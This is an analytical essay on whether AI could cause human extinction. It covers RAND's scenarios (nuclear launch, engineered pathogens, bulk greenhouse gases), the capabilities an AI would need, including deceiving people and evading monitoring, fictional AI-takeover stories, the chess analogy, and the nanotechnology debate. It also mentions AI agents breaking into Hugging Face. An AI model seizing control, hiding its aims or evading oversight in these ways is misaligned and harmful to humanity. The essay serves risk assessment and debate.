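Edward Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos, where they were designing the bomb. Hans Bethe, another physicist there, recalled in an interview quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* that Konopinski showed ignition to be "incredibly impossible". Further calculations by Bethe and Teller supported this before the first test in July 1945. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a 1946 report.

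They compared how fast the hot air would gain energy with how fast it would lose it. A reaction can spread only if it produces energy faster than the energy escapes. In very hot air, colliding nitrogen nuclei would release energy, but electrons would absorb part of it and quickly radiate it away. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of the energy would leave without heating the air nearby.

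The three physicists had no measurements of how often nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed a rate that was probably much too high. Even then, more energy would be lost than gained at every temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* explains that no bomb they were considering could have reached the most extreme temperatures anyway. The report still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and there was little experimental evidence.

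Some people stayed nervous. When James Conant, one of the leaders of the bomb project, watched the first test, the flash was so bright and lasted so long that for a moment he thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

This case counts against the idea that people are poor at inventing ways to destroy life. People can imagine disasters that are physically impossible, and a frightening story is not evidence that the danger is real. Instead of dismissing the fear as far-fetched, the physicists identified the process that would have to occur and showed that it could not sustain itself, even on assumptions that favoured it. Rutherford and the aviation analysts had no comparable argument.

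Ruling out extinction by AI in the same way would be harder. The 1946 calculation covered one physical process in a substance of known composition. A sceptic would have to rule out every process that an AI might use to cause extinction, including any that nobody has discovered.

### How much does a failed search prove?

The strength of the human version depends on how likely people would be to find a route if there were one. Let *p* be the chance that a route exists, as someone judges it before any search, and let *s* be the chance that the search would find an existing route. After the search fails, the chance that a route exists is

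*p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *p*)

Suppose, as a made-up example, that there is a 20 percent chance that a route to destruction exists. If a search would find an existing route 90 percent of the time, a failed search lowers that chance to about 2 percent. If it would find one only 30 percent of the time, the chance falls only to about 15 percent. Two people who agree that every search has failed can still disagree greatly about how safe we are, because they disagree about how likely the searches were to succeed.

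The historical cases suggest some reasons why *s* might be low. A crucial fact may be undiscovered, as in 1933, or specialists in different fields may each hold part of the answer. Someone may also find a route and keep it secret. Szilard hid his patent, and Nielsen recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, said he knew a way to make a bomb so simple that he did not want to describe it. Responsible people have good reason not to publish a convincing account of how to end humanity, because it would be dangerous.

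We cannot use these cases to estimate *s*, however, because we remember them for how they turned out. People quote Rutherford's remark because it was wrong, and few collect the many cases in which an expert correctly called something impossible. For a fair test, someone would have to list destructive ideas when they are first proposed, record what experts think at the time, and wait to see which ones prove real. Even that list would omit the most important cases, those that caused human extinction, because nobody would be left to record them.

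The cases refute the claim that experts would certainly have noticed a route by now, but they don't show that a route exists or is likely.

### Nielsen's recipes for ruin

Another approach is to ask what nature permits, regardless of what people have thought of. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether there is a simple recipe that a bright teenager could follow to build a world-destroying device with $10,000 and a month's work, without arousing suspicion. He calls such a recipe a *recipe for ruin*. The answer depends on physics and existing technology, and would be the same if nobody ever built an AI.

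The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is a broader version of the same worry. It holds that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation very likely, unless they become far better at preventing misuse. Nielsen uses the name to mean that there is a cheap and easy technology that could end humanity or kill, say, more than 90 percent of people. Our survival of every invention so far does not guarantee that we can survive the next one.

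Some people reply that if such a recipe were possible, it would already have happened by chance. Nielsen discusses this reply using ice-nine, a fictional form of ice in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. Ice-nine is solid at room temperature and turns any water it touches into more ice-nine, so a single crystal could freeze the oceans. Water molecules have been colliding for billions of years without producing it, so it is very unlikely to appear by accident soon. But a fairly simple arrangement of molecules could be too improbable to have formed by chance, and a designer would not have to rely on chance.

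Mirror bacteria illustrate this gap between chance and design. Evolution could not have produced them from existing life, so their absence from Earth is not reassuring. Nature has also come close to a recipe for ruin at least once, about 2.4 billion years ago, when some bacteria evolved a form of photosynthesis that released oxygen. The oxygen was poisonous to much of the life around them and very probably caused a mass extinction.

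These examples make recipes for ruin conceivable, but they are not strong evidence that a cheap one exists. Ice-nine is fiction, the oxygen catastrophe took a very long time, and, as Nielsen points out, a compelling story can still be false. Many of the people Nielsen asked could not imagine such a recipe, though quite a few scientists with a broad knowledge of technology found one plausible.

Even if a recipe for ruin exists, a superintelligence might not be able to find it. Nielsen notes that human knowledge is probably very far from complete, so an AI might speed up science enormously and still not discover the recipes. Some discoveries also require expensive equipment or experiments, not just thought. Nielsen's intuition is that recipes for ruin exist and that a superintelligence could find them in the near future, but he doesn't claim to have shown this.

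He also says that pessimists mistake "I don't know of a solution" for "there is no solution". In the 1970s many people expected population growth to end in calamity, but birth control, urbanisation and better farming largely removed the danger. The human version of the argument has a similar flaw when it moves too quickly from "we know of no route" to "there is no route". There may be undiscovered ways to cause destruction, but there may also be undiscovered defences against them.

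Evidence about AI can help only with the second of Nielsen's questions, and the mathematical results of 2026 help less than they might, because no proof-checker can confirm that a recipe for ruin would work. An AI would have to judge one from theory and from tests of its parts, as Adamala and her colleagues did when they assessed mirror bacteria from experiments on mirror proteins and knowledge of ordinary bacteria. They had enough evidence for a serious warning, but they could not be sure that they were right.

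## The RAND study: an attempt to describe how AI could cause extinction

The physicists who feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere had one process to examine. In May 2025, three RAND researchers published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which attempted to answer a much broader question. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, proposed the project and wrote the report with Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. Lathrop had contributed to the work on AI, and Moon to the work on nuclear war, in an earlier RAND assessment of global catastrophes (2024).

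Vermeer describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He began as a sceptic, to whom pandemics and nuclear war seemed more real than AI doom. Forecasters often put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10 percent, but his team doubted that such numbers help anyone make policy. They decided to work out in detail how AI could cause extinction.

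The RAND team hypothesized that "no scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat". They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for AI to kill them all with any tools it might have. The hypothesis goes further than the human version of the dismissal, which assumes only that people have so far failed to describe a convincing route. The team then looked for a scenario that would prove the hypothesis wrong.

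The RAND researchers counted only the death of every human as extinction, so the collapse of civilisation did not qualify. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They applied this test to three threats that many people already consider existential: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

### Nuclear weapons

According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers considered three ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government might deliberately give AI a part in launch decisions. An AI might use political disinformation or false technical data to deceive the people who make those decisions. Or it might take control of the weapons without authorisation while safeguards were weak.

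Vermeer supposes that an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries possess, and argues that the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would still probably leave some people alive. To kill all of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people, each warhead would have to kill nearly 700,000 on average, and many people live far from any city. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Even if an AI aimed them at the places with the most fuel to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

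This is the strongest part of the study because it resembles the 1946 calculation about the atmosphere. It assumes the AI can use every existing weapon and tests whether they would be enough to cause extinction, so the result doesn't depend on how clever the AI is. The comparison with the meteor is weaker, because people might not survive even a smaller amount of ash. The calculation also covers only existing weapons, and only what they would do by themselves.

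### Pathogens

The researchers took pandemics more seriously, although the arithmetic at first seems reassuring. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would spare one person in 10,000:

8,200,000,000 × 0.0001 = 820,000 survivors

Vermeer thinks that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. A pathogen that killed 99.9999 percent would still leave about 8,200.

He nevertheless concludes that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with close to 100 percent lethality, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. He presumably considers several together because a person who survives one disease may die of another.

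But a combination does much less about people who never catch any of the diseases. If one person in 1,000 avoided infection, about 8.2 million people would survive even if the diseases killed everyone else. Vermeer calls this the key limitation. Some communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, and the AI would need another way to reach them.

The AI would have to do this while the society that kept it running was falling apart. The researchers expected that the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. Human helpers could work for the AI at first, but they would be dying in the same pandemic, so it would eventually need capable robots. The researchers could not determine whether this route was likely to lead to extinction, but they could not rule it out.

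### Greenhouse gases

Ordinary climate change did not pass the test either. If an AI merely accelerated it, Vermeer argues, people would move to places that were still habitable, even if that meant living near the poles.

However, some gases warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, and industry can produce them in bulk. The team calculated that a few hundred megatons would make the Earth too hot for people to live anywhere on it. That is less than the mass of plastic made each year.

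Being adaptable or widely dispersed would not help people in this scenario, because every refuge would become uninhabitable. The obstacle is making the gases, because an AI would have to organise chemical production on an enormous scale while hiding its purpose and evading international monitoring. It would also have to hide the effects, since people who noticed them early could stop the factories. The RAND study called this scenario "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but found it unclear how AI would help bring it about.

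### The four capabilities

From the three scenarios, the team drew up a list of what an AI would need in order to wipe out humanity:

1. The objective of causing extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. The ability to keep going without humans to maintain it.

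They concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. An AI with all four might still fail, because people might detect and stop it. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face took small steps towards the second and third capabilities on this list, but the incident provides very little evidence about how an AI could manage without people.

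The researchers had said they would not ask whether an AI would try to cause extinction, but they included the objective on the list because none of their three scenarios could plausibly cause extinction by accident. The AI need not come up with this objective itself, because a person could give it one. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that tried to cause mass death, shows that some people have had aims of this kind.

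The team's finding about intent also applies only to the scenarios they studied. Other routes to extinction might not require an intention to kill, though Vermeer's article presents the four capabilities as general requirements.

### Did the study refute its own hypothesis?

A single sound scenario would have refuted the RAND hypothesis, but failing to find one would not have proved it, because the team examined only three scenarios and might have missed a sound one.

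The results undermine the team's original reason for the hypothesis. The team had expected human numbers, dispersal and adaptability to be enough against any tool an AI might have, but calculated that the greenhouse gases would overcome all three. In that scenario, people are protected instead by the difficulty of making so much gas without anyone noticing. That may be a very good protection, but it could weaken as factories became more automated.

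The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis harder to refute. A scenario in which an AI had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone would not conclusively be an extinction threat, so the hypothesis could still be true. But the doom argument requires only that the danger be likely enough to warrant action, and a 10 percent chance would surely qualify. Rabi made the same point to Fermi about the chain reaction.

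The study comes closer to a refutation if the question is whether a route to extinction exists. It describes a physical means that would be sufficient, and Vermeer accepts that an AI with the necessary abilities is plausible. A sceptic can still reply that the study doesn't connect the two, since its authors could not say how AI would contribute. The study therefore describes more of a route than the human version's premise suggests, but not a convincing plan.

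The team also admitted that testing each threat separately might make extinction look harder than it is. A capable adversary could combine several methods, so that no single one had to kill everybody. Survivors of a collapse would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so the species might die out even if enough people survived the original attack to rebuild it. The figure of 820,000 survivors is therefore less reassuring than it looks, even though a few thousand people may be able to revive humanity.

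*Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature on possible causes, also concludes that extinction cannot be ruled out, even though it may seem unlikely. It includes AI and engineered biology among the new threats.

Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard for AI to cause human extinction, but that it is "not absurd" to think it could happen. He opposes shutting down AI development, because people value its benefits and should not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research.

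These measures make sense whether or not AI is the cause of the danger. But his case against a shutdown doesn't follow from the calculations. It depends on how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for the benefits of AI, and the study doesn't estimate that chance.

### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply

The month after the report appeared, the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation concerned with threats to humanity's survival, published a reply with three main objections.

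One criticism was that the RAND team gave no reason why an advanced AI would restrict itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. This is correct, and it limits what can be inferred from the study. The team chose threats people already recognised, but a superintelligence would be most worrying if it could find threats people had missed.

The Observatory also objected that the researchers were trying to predict what a mind vastly superior to their own would do. This objection is stronger against some of their conclusions than others. Calculating how much damage a fixed number of warheads can do doesn't require predicting an AI's strategy. But when Vermeer says that reaching isolated communities would be very difficult, he is judging which methods an AI might find, and he could be overconfident.

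The most important objection was about the goal. Someone who wants power over a population rarely needs to kill all of it. The Observatory's example was the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, after which the 9 million inhabitants of the Netherlands surrendered. The deaths amounted to

1,150 / 9,000,000 = 0.013 percent of the population

In RAND's pandemic example, humanity escapes extinction even though only about 0.01 percent of people survive. The country in the Rotterdam example lost control of its future after a similarly tiny proportion of its people died. An AI might find it far easier to make people surrender than to kill them all.

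The example exaggerates how easy this would be. The figure of 1,150 leaves out everyone who died elsewhere during the invasion, and the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country. An AI would need a comparable way to enforce its demands. The occupation also ended after five years because other countries kept fighting. A takeover by AI would have to leave no country strong enough to reverse it.

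Still, the objection exposes a real gap, because the RAND team did not study loss of control. The team stated its question clearly, so it can't be criticised for answering a narrower one than its critics prefer. But readers would be wrong to treat its results as an answer to the whole doom argument.

Losing control of AI could also make extinction easier. The Observatory argued that an AI already in power could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. Most of the obstacles in RAND's scenarios come from human resistance, since people would notice the factories, retreat to safe places or stop maintaining the machines. An AI with no effective opponents would have less need for secrecy and could wait until it no longer needed human workers, though it would still need a reason to kill people.

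The Observatory suggested that such an AI might manipulate people through the media, or steal money and use it to hire them. It admitted that this was speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it.

### Should critics have to name a strategy?

A reader of the reply defended RAND, arguing that a rogue AI would have only a limited set of tools no matter how intelligent it was, so RAND's critics should begin by naming a strategy that would work. The reader also accused the Observatory of moving the goalposts from extinction to loss of control.

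This demand is partly fair. If critics can answer every failed search by saying that a superintelligence would think of something else, no search could ever count in the sceptic's favour. RAND at least made claims that others can check. Anyone who thinks the team underestimated an AI's ability to reach isolated communities should be able to say which assumption is wrong.

Some people have tried to meet the demand. Another participant in the exchange suggested that a ruling AI could order one part of the population to kill another, and pointed out that past genocides had required little technology. The blogger Sean Goedecke lists robots taking over, self-replicating machines, and changes that would make the planet unlivable. He also writes that a determined AI could "surely find some way" to kill the survivors of a nuclear war, but this does not explain how the AI would do it, and RAND considered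 that step difficult. These suggestions add possibilities but do not show that any of them would work.

The demand is less reasonable if it means giving no weight to strategies nobody has described. Strong Go moves and mathematical proofs existed before anyone could describe them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further and argue that people can predict defeat without knowing the winning plan. RAND's study cannot show whether they are right, because it tests only plans the researchers could describe.

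### Later lists of pathways

Two months after RAND's report, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) offered another answer to people who ask "But how?" It sorts events in which AI kills all or nearly all humans into five categories, based on who intends the killing: nobody, a state, an institution, an individual or small group, or the AI itself. The categories are defined so that any such event must fit at least one of them.

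That completeness is easy to achieve because the categories describe who intends the killing, not how it happens. Someone could sort every possible route to extinction this way without knowing whether any would work. Critch and Tsimerman therefore illustrate each category with a fictional scenario.

By RAND's stricter test, these stories leave out a lot. In the story about states, automated armies escalate a war that kills *almost* all humans. In the story about institutions, a robotics company releases pathogens and *most* people die. Neither story explains what happens to the survivors. In the story about individuals, a group practises its attack in a simulated world until it has solved every problem, which assumes the simulation is accurate enough to reveal them all.

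The story about an AI's own intentions is more useful because it puts takeover before extinction. Two AI systems seize control of the internet and many of the world's robots. Some people side with them, and together they win a global war. The survivors live pleasantly under AI rule until the systems have built an economy that doesn't need humans, and then the systems kill them. The systems acquire the fourth of RAND's capabilities while they are already in power, so they don't have to keep themselves running during a collapse. The story is fiction, not evidence that the takeover would succeed, but it shows why a test of sudden extinction could miss a slower route.

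Their story about unintended killing differs more sharply from RAND's scenarios. In it, machines gradually take over the economy and politics, farming becomes less profitable than building infrastructure for machines, and most of the remaining people starve. No AI needs the objective of causing extinction, which was the first item on RAND's list.

By September 2026 the general press was covering the question, after researchers at Anthropic publicly warned that AI could destroy humanity. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths that worry experts: people using very powerful AI as a weapon, and people losing control of it. Each could include many specific routes.

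The following month, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) released a much longer analysis, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They discuss infrastructure, cyberattacks, military escalation, biological and chemical misuse, economic disruption, political destabilisation, concentrated power, and combinations of these, and they acknowledge that the list is not exhaustive. The preprint contains no new data and no estimate of the probability of extinction. It is more useful as a guide to what an argument for extinction would have to establish than as evidence that extinction is likely.

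The RAND study distinguishes human extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from a permanent loss of human influence, and insists that evidence for one is not evidence for the others. To show that AI could cause extinction, and not only a terrible disaster, an argument must explain how an initial harm spreads, why people fail to stop it, and why nobody survives.

Their treatment of probability helps to locate what RAND did. Let *c* be the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and let *q* be the chance that humanity would come through it alive, able to rebuild and still in charge of its future. The chance of a permanent disaster that involves such a catastrophe is then

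*c* × (1 − *q*)

With made-up values of 10 percent for *c* and 95 percent for *q*, the result is 0.5 percent. The total risk also includes the chance that people permanently lose control without any such catastrophe. RAND's calculations concern only part of *q*, the chance that at least some people survive. They don't cover how likely the catastrophe is, whether the survivors could recover, or how likely people are to lose control without it.

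None of these later works describes a physical mechanism as precisely as RAND's calculation about greenhouse gases. RAND's scenarios are specific enough to calculate but cover only three threats. Critch and Tsimerman's categories cover every case, but they are too general to show much about what is physically possible. Nobody has produced the complete and specific list that a sceptic would need to rule out extinction by elimination.

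## Yudkowsky and Soares: predicting defeat without knowing the plan

People who think a superintelligence could defeat humanity often decline to say exactly how, and they don't see this as a weakness in their case. Someone playing Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can be almost certain of losing without knowing which moves will beat them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use this comparison in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that people would lose to an AI generally more competent than they are, just as they lose to Stockfish. Someone would have to be as good as the AI at achieving goals to predict exactly how people would lose.

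If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the human version of the dismissal proves very little, because people would fail to describe a winning strategy even if there was one. But chess players expect to lose to Stockfish because it has beaten strong players in many games. There is no such record of conflicts between humanity and a superintelligence, so their prediction of defeat depends on how closely such a conflict would resemble chess.

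### From Vinge's wall to Stockfish

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave an early form of the idea in a 1993 essay on superhuman machines, where he described "an opaque wall across the future", a phrase that Nielsen quotes. Writers find it hard to portray characters much cleverer than themselves convincingly, and Vinge thought a world run by such minds would be just as hard to imagine. Nielsen adds that we can see a little way through the wall, because a superintelligence could not break the laws of physics or prove that 2 + 2 = 5.

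Yudkowsky added to Vinge's point about what people cannot foresee by arguing that they can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, he wrote that he could not predict Garry Kasparov's moves against a weaker player but could predict that Kasparov would win.

In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky made the much stronger claim that a sufficiently capable system with even a modest channel to the outside world could gain overwhelming power without difficulty.

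*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) also contains a long story about an AI called Sable that causes human extinction, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't base their argument on it. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page on the book's website, they ask readers to imagine someone predicting that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. Anyone could invent hundreds of stories in which this happens and hundreds in which it doesn't, but counting them would not show which outcome is more likely. They think a good future with superintelligence is a similarly narrow outcome that will not happen unless whatever is steering the world aims for it.

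On the same page they summarise the argument meant to support their prediction. Researchers are trying to build AIs far smarter than any human and will probably succeed. Current methods give people very little control over what future those AIs steer towards, and most of the possible futures are bad. This summary assumes that the AIs could steer the future even if people resisted. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defends this assumption in a chapter called "We'd Lose", which covers questions such as how an AI could threaten anyone while stuck inside a computer, according to the book's *Resources for Chapter 6*. A review in Lawfare concludes that the book does not settle whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

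The chess comparison is also common among general readers. One reader told the political writer Richard Hanania that he couldn't say how an AI might take over the world, just as he couldn't say which moves Magnus Carlsen would play to win a chess game. Hanania replied that people could at least try to work out the easiest or likeliest paths, since blocking those might delay a takeover. His reply is sensible even if the reader is right, because a chess player who expects to lose can still protect the king.

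### Games that skill cannot win

Being much cleverer than your opponent does not guarantee a win in every game. In noughts and crosses, or tic-tac-toe, two competent players always draw. A superintelligence could not beat a careful ten-year-old, because the replies that prevent a loss are easy to learn.

One of Hanania's readers said he was already intelligent enough never to lose at noughts and crosses. But he said an AI would still beat him if he had to play it a million games in a week, because he would get tired or run out of time and make a mistake.

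His example shows that the usual condition, that skill wins only if a winning line exists, needs qualifying. A player needs a line that wins whatever the opponent does only if the opponent is perfect; otherwise it is enough to reach positions where the opponent is likely to go wrong. Humanity is fallible, so a sceptic cannot rely on the absence of a perfect plan and has to show that people would have a large enough advantage to survive their mistakes. Chess players can measure this kind of advantage.

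### Playing without a queen

Robert Miles compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a chess grandmaster. Miles thought the details of such a fight were beside the point because the amateur could not expect to win. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested this argument using games played at odds, in which the stronger player starts with a piece missing.

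Chess ratings give a rough estimate of how hopeless an equal game would be. If one player's rating is *D* points below the other's, the weaker player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

The blogger titotal has a self-estimated chess rating of about 1,100, while Stockfish's is 3,549. That 2,449-point gap gives titotal an expected score of about one in 1.3 million. Yet titotal won nine games out of ten when Stockfish started without its queen, and about half when it started without two bishops. Titotal took about 50 games to get a first win when only a rook was missing, and never won when only a knight was missing.

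The winning method was to exchange pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, a full set of pieces is worth 39 points and a set without the queen is worth 30, an advantage of 30 percent. After both sides lose their bishops and knights, the score is 27 to 18, an advantage of 50 percent. The stronger player also has fewer pieces left for setting traps, so keeping the fight simple helps the side with more resources and less skill.

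Stockfish was not the most dangerous opponent for this experiment, however. Like Samuel's checkers program, it looks for moves that are good against strong replies, and a player who is a queen down has none. A program in that position has the best chance of winning if it plays moves that a human will answer badly. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's methods, now has versions that its developers trained for games at odds.

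The special training made a large difference. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports two matches at knight odds. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara comfortably beat a version of Leela that used a strong ordinary network. In December Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, lost to a version that used a specialised one. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes an unofficial match at a slower pace, in which the specialised network won 14 of 18 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman and lost two.

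The world's best chess players now lose fast games to the program Leela even when they start with an extra knight. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, ranked second in the world, lost 14 to 2. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the program, reported in a discussion with Blass (2025), *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, that Fabiano Caruana lost 8.5 to 0.5. The table shows how the result depends on the handicap and how long the humans have to think.

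| Missing piece | Human side | Pace | Program's wins | Draws | Human wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Navara, March 2024 | Fast | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Knight | Liang, December 2024 | Fast | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | Slow | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | Slow | 18 | 8 | 5 |
| Queen | Very strong online players, to January 2025 | One minute each for the whole game | 338 | 50 | 58 |

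Nine of the 17 players in Jerusalem held master titles, and every player had at least 90 minutes. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), nobody beat the program at rook odds with an accuracy score below 97 percent. Players who scored as high as 90 to 92 percent lost. The program kept the position complicated and gradually reduced its disadvantage until one serious mistake by the human made the game close. It then usually won as the human made further small mistakes.

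The humans played much better with more time. From the program's results at rook odds, Kaufman's team estimated that people play about 600 rating points better in slow games than in fast ones. When the program played without its queen, the best players needed only one extra second per move, or two minutes on the clock instead of one, to come out ahead.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) recounts that in March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player who could make a winning score over 30 consecutive fast games against the program when it gave up its queen in return for a knight. Several grandmasters failed. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best fast players, succeeded, by 20 points to 14.

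These results support both sides. A queen's advantage is decisive in theory, so the program wins these games from positions it would lose against correct play. An expert asked at the start to describe a winning plan for the program would rightly say that none exists. This is a serious problem for anyone who infers safety from the absence of a convincing plan.

However, a large enough handicap cancels any increase in skill. An amateur with an extra queen beats Stockfish, and a grandmaster with an extra knight and plenty of time can avoid losing to the specialised program. People had to play the games to find these limits, because nobody could have calculated them just from knowing that the program plays better than people do.

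### Which game would a conflict with humanity resemble?

According to titotal, the result depends on how early people notice a hostile AI. If they notice it early, the world's armies could combine against it while it still depends on people for electricity and computers, which would give humanity a far greater advantage than an extra queen in chess. But titotal also lists features of the real world that chess lacks and that favour the more intelligent side, including secret information, new technology and the chance to turn opponents against one another.

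A reader of the experiment objected to the assumption that people would find the AI early, arguing that detecting deception is a contest of intelligence and that a superintelligence would hide the conflict until it was sure of winning. This is plausible for a system that good at deception, but less capable systems will probably come first, and some will make mistakes. OpenAI's agents left warning signs for weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, but staff misread them, so the incident gives limited support to either side.

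The AI might also start with more resources than titotal supposes. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs no more capable than humans could still win if they came to outnumber people and hold more resources. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) describes two ways superhuman systems might take control: they could destroy humanity quickly, or they could gradually acquire power because their intelligence lets them gain more of it than people do. In the gradual case, an AI would acquire whatever it lacked before any open conflict.

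Practice is another important difference. The program that lost to Navara already played ordinary chess far better than he did, but it needed special training before it could reliably beat grandmasters from a bad position. Kaufman's team then chose its openings partly by how it performed against people. By December 2025 its versions had played more than a million games at odds. An AI that plotted against humanity might practise parts of its plan, but it could not rehearse the whole conflict against real opponents.

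Chance also matters more outside chess. A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, a copy of titotal's essay on the forum LessWrong, compared acting in the real world to predicting the weather. A meteorologist is much better than an amateur at predicting tomorrow's weather, but hardly better at predicting whether it will rain on a particular day next year. In a single contest with so much uncertainty, greater intelligence might not decide the result.

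This would reassure us more if there were going to be only one contest. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an attempt by an AI to seize control has a 2 percent chance of success. If there are 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98^50 = 0.64

or 64 percent. The attempts would not really be independent, since people would learn from each failure and might shut down similar systems. But people could not learn from a success that permanently removed their control.

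Finally, someone who loses at chess knows the rules, but a superintelligence might defeat people by using some regularity in nature or human psychology that nobody has discovered. Yudkowsky illustrates this with people in the thirteenth century looking at the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not understand why cold air came out, because they did not know the physics it relies on. The possibility of an undiscovered regularity makes human predictions less reliable, but it doesn't show that one exists or that an AI could find it without a great deal of research.

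The comparison with chess therefore gives us reason to expect to lose to an AI, without being able to say how, if it were much better than people at the skills that decide a conflict and if those skills could overcome humanity's initial advantages. Neither condition follows from the definition of superintelligence, which covers an AI's capabilities but not its starting position.

### The dispute over nanotechnology

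In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky did give an example of how an AI might win. It would persuade someone to do laboratory work without knowing whom the work was for, and that work would produce microscopic machines that copied themselves, spread around the world and killed everyone at once. He called this a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this much and would probably think of something better.

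In September 2023 titotal published a critique of the science behind these machines, which Yudkowsky had named "diamondoid bacteria". The idea comes from proposals to build diamond-like structures by placing atoms one at a time. The essay found that only a small group of researchers had pursued this, mostly through theory and computer simulation, and that experimenters had not managed to build diamond this way. It concluded that the machines were unlikely to appear soon and that even a highly intelligent AI would probably need a long series of experiments to make them.

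Supporters of the example can point to bacteria, which are already microscopic machines that copy themselves. Yudkowsky also mentioned AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Critics had once told him that even a superintelligence might need impossibly large computers to do this. Both replies give the example some support, but bacteria evolved through billions of years of trial and error, and AlphaFold learned from protein structures that scientists had spent decades measuring.

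Much of the disagreement is about how far an AI could get by thinking. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Hanania quotes, argues that science depends on observation, so making scientists think a thousand times faster would not make science a thousand times faster. Particle accelerators and clinical trials would still produce data at the same rate.

Nielsen draws a more useful distinction. Where the facts depend on history, as in medicine, theory can't replace observation. For example, nobody could deduce from the laws of physics that human bodies use DNA. But where people already have an extremely accurate theory, an AI might discover a great deal by working out its consequences. His example is public-key cryptography, which people discovered by working from ideas they already had.

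Nanotechnology falls between these cases. Physicists have accurate equations for how atoms behave, but they cannot solve them for most large systems. Nielsen notes that, as far as he knows, nobody has derived even the ordinary equations of flowing water from quantum theory. An AI might do much better, but this would be a difficult scientific achievement, and intelligence alone may not be enough.

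The 2025 book faces a similar objection. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* points out that Yudkowsky and Soares describe some systems as too complex for anyone, however clever, to predict in detail. Yet they also expect an AI to learn quickly how to invent custom life forms and self-replicating factories. They could answer that a designer needs to find only one system simple enough to predict. That would remove the contradiction, but they would still have to show that such a system could defeat humanity.

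If titotal is right about the machines, that does not refute the claim that some route exists, because Yudkowsky's example was only one of many possible routes. A chess player who wrongly expects Stockfish to attack on the left would still lose to an attack on the right. But Yudkowsky offered the example as a lower bound, and a lower bound supports the argument only if it is sound. Without it, he has less reason to say that gaining overwhelming power would not be difficult, and the argument depends more on the comparison with chess.

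### The charge that nothing could refute it

Some critics think this way of arguing makes the doom argument impossible to test. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the position unscientific and asked what its testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how people would know they were entering a danger zone. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave their critique of Yudkowsky and Soares the title *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.

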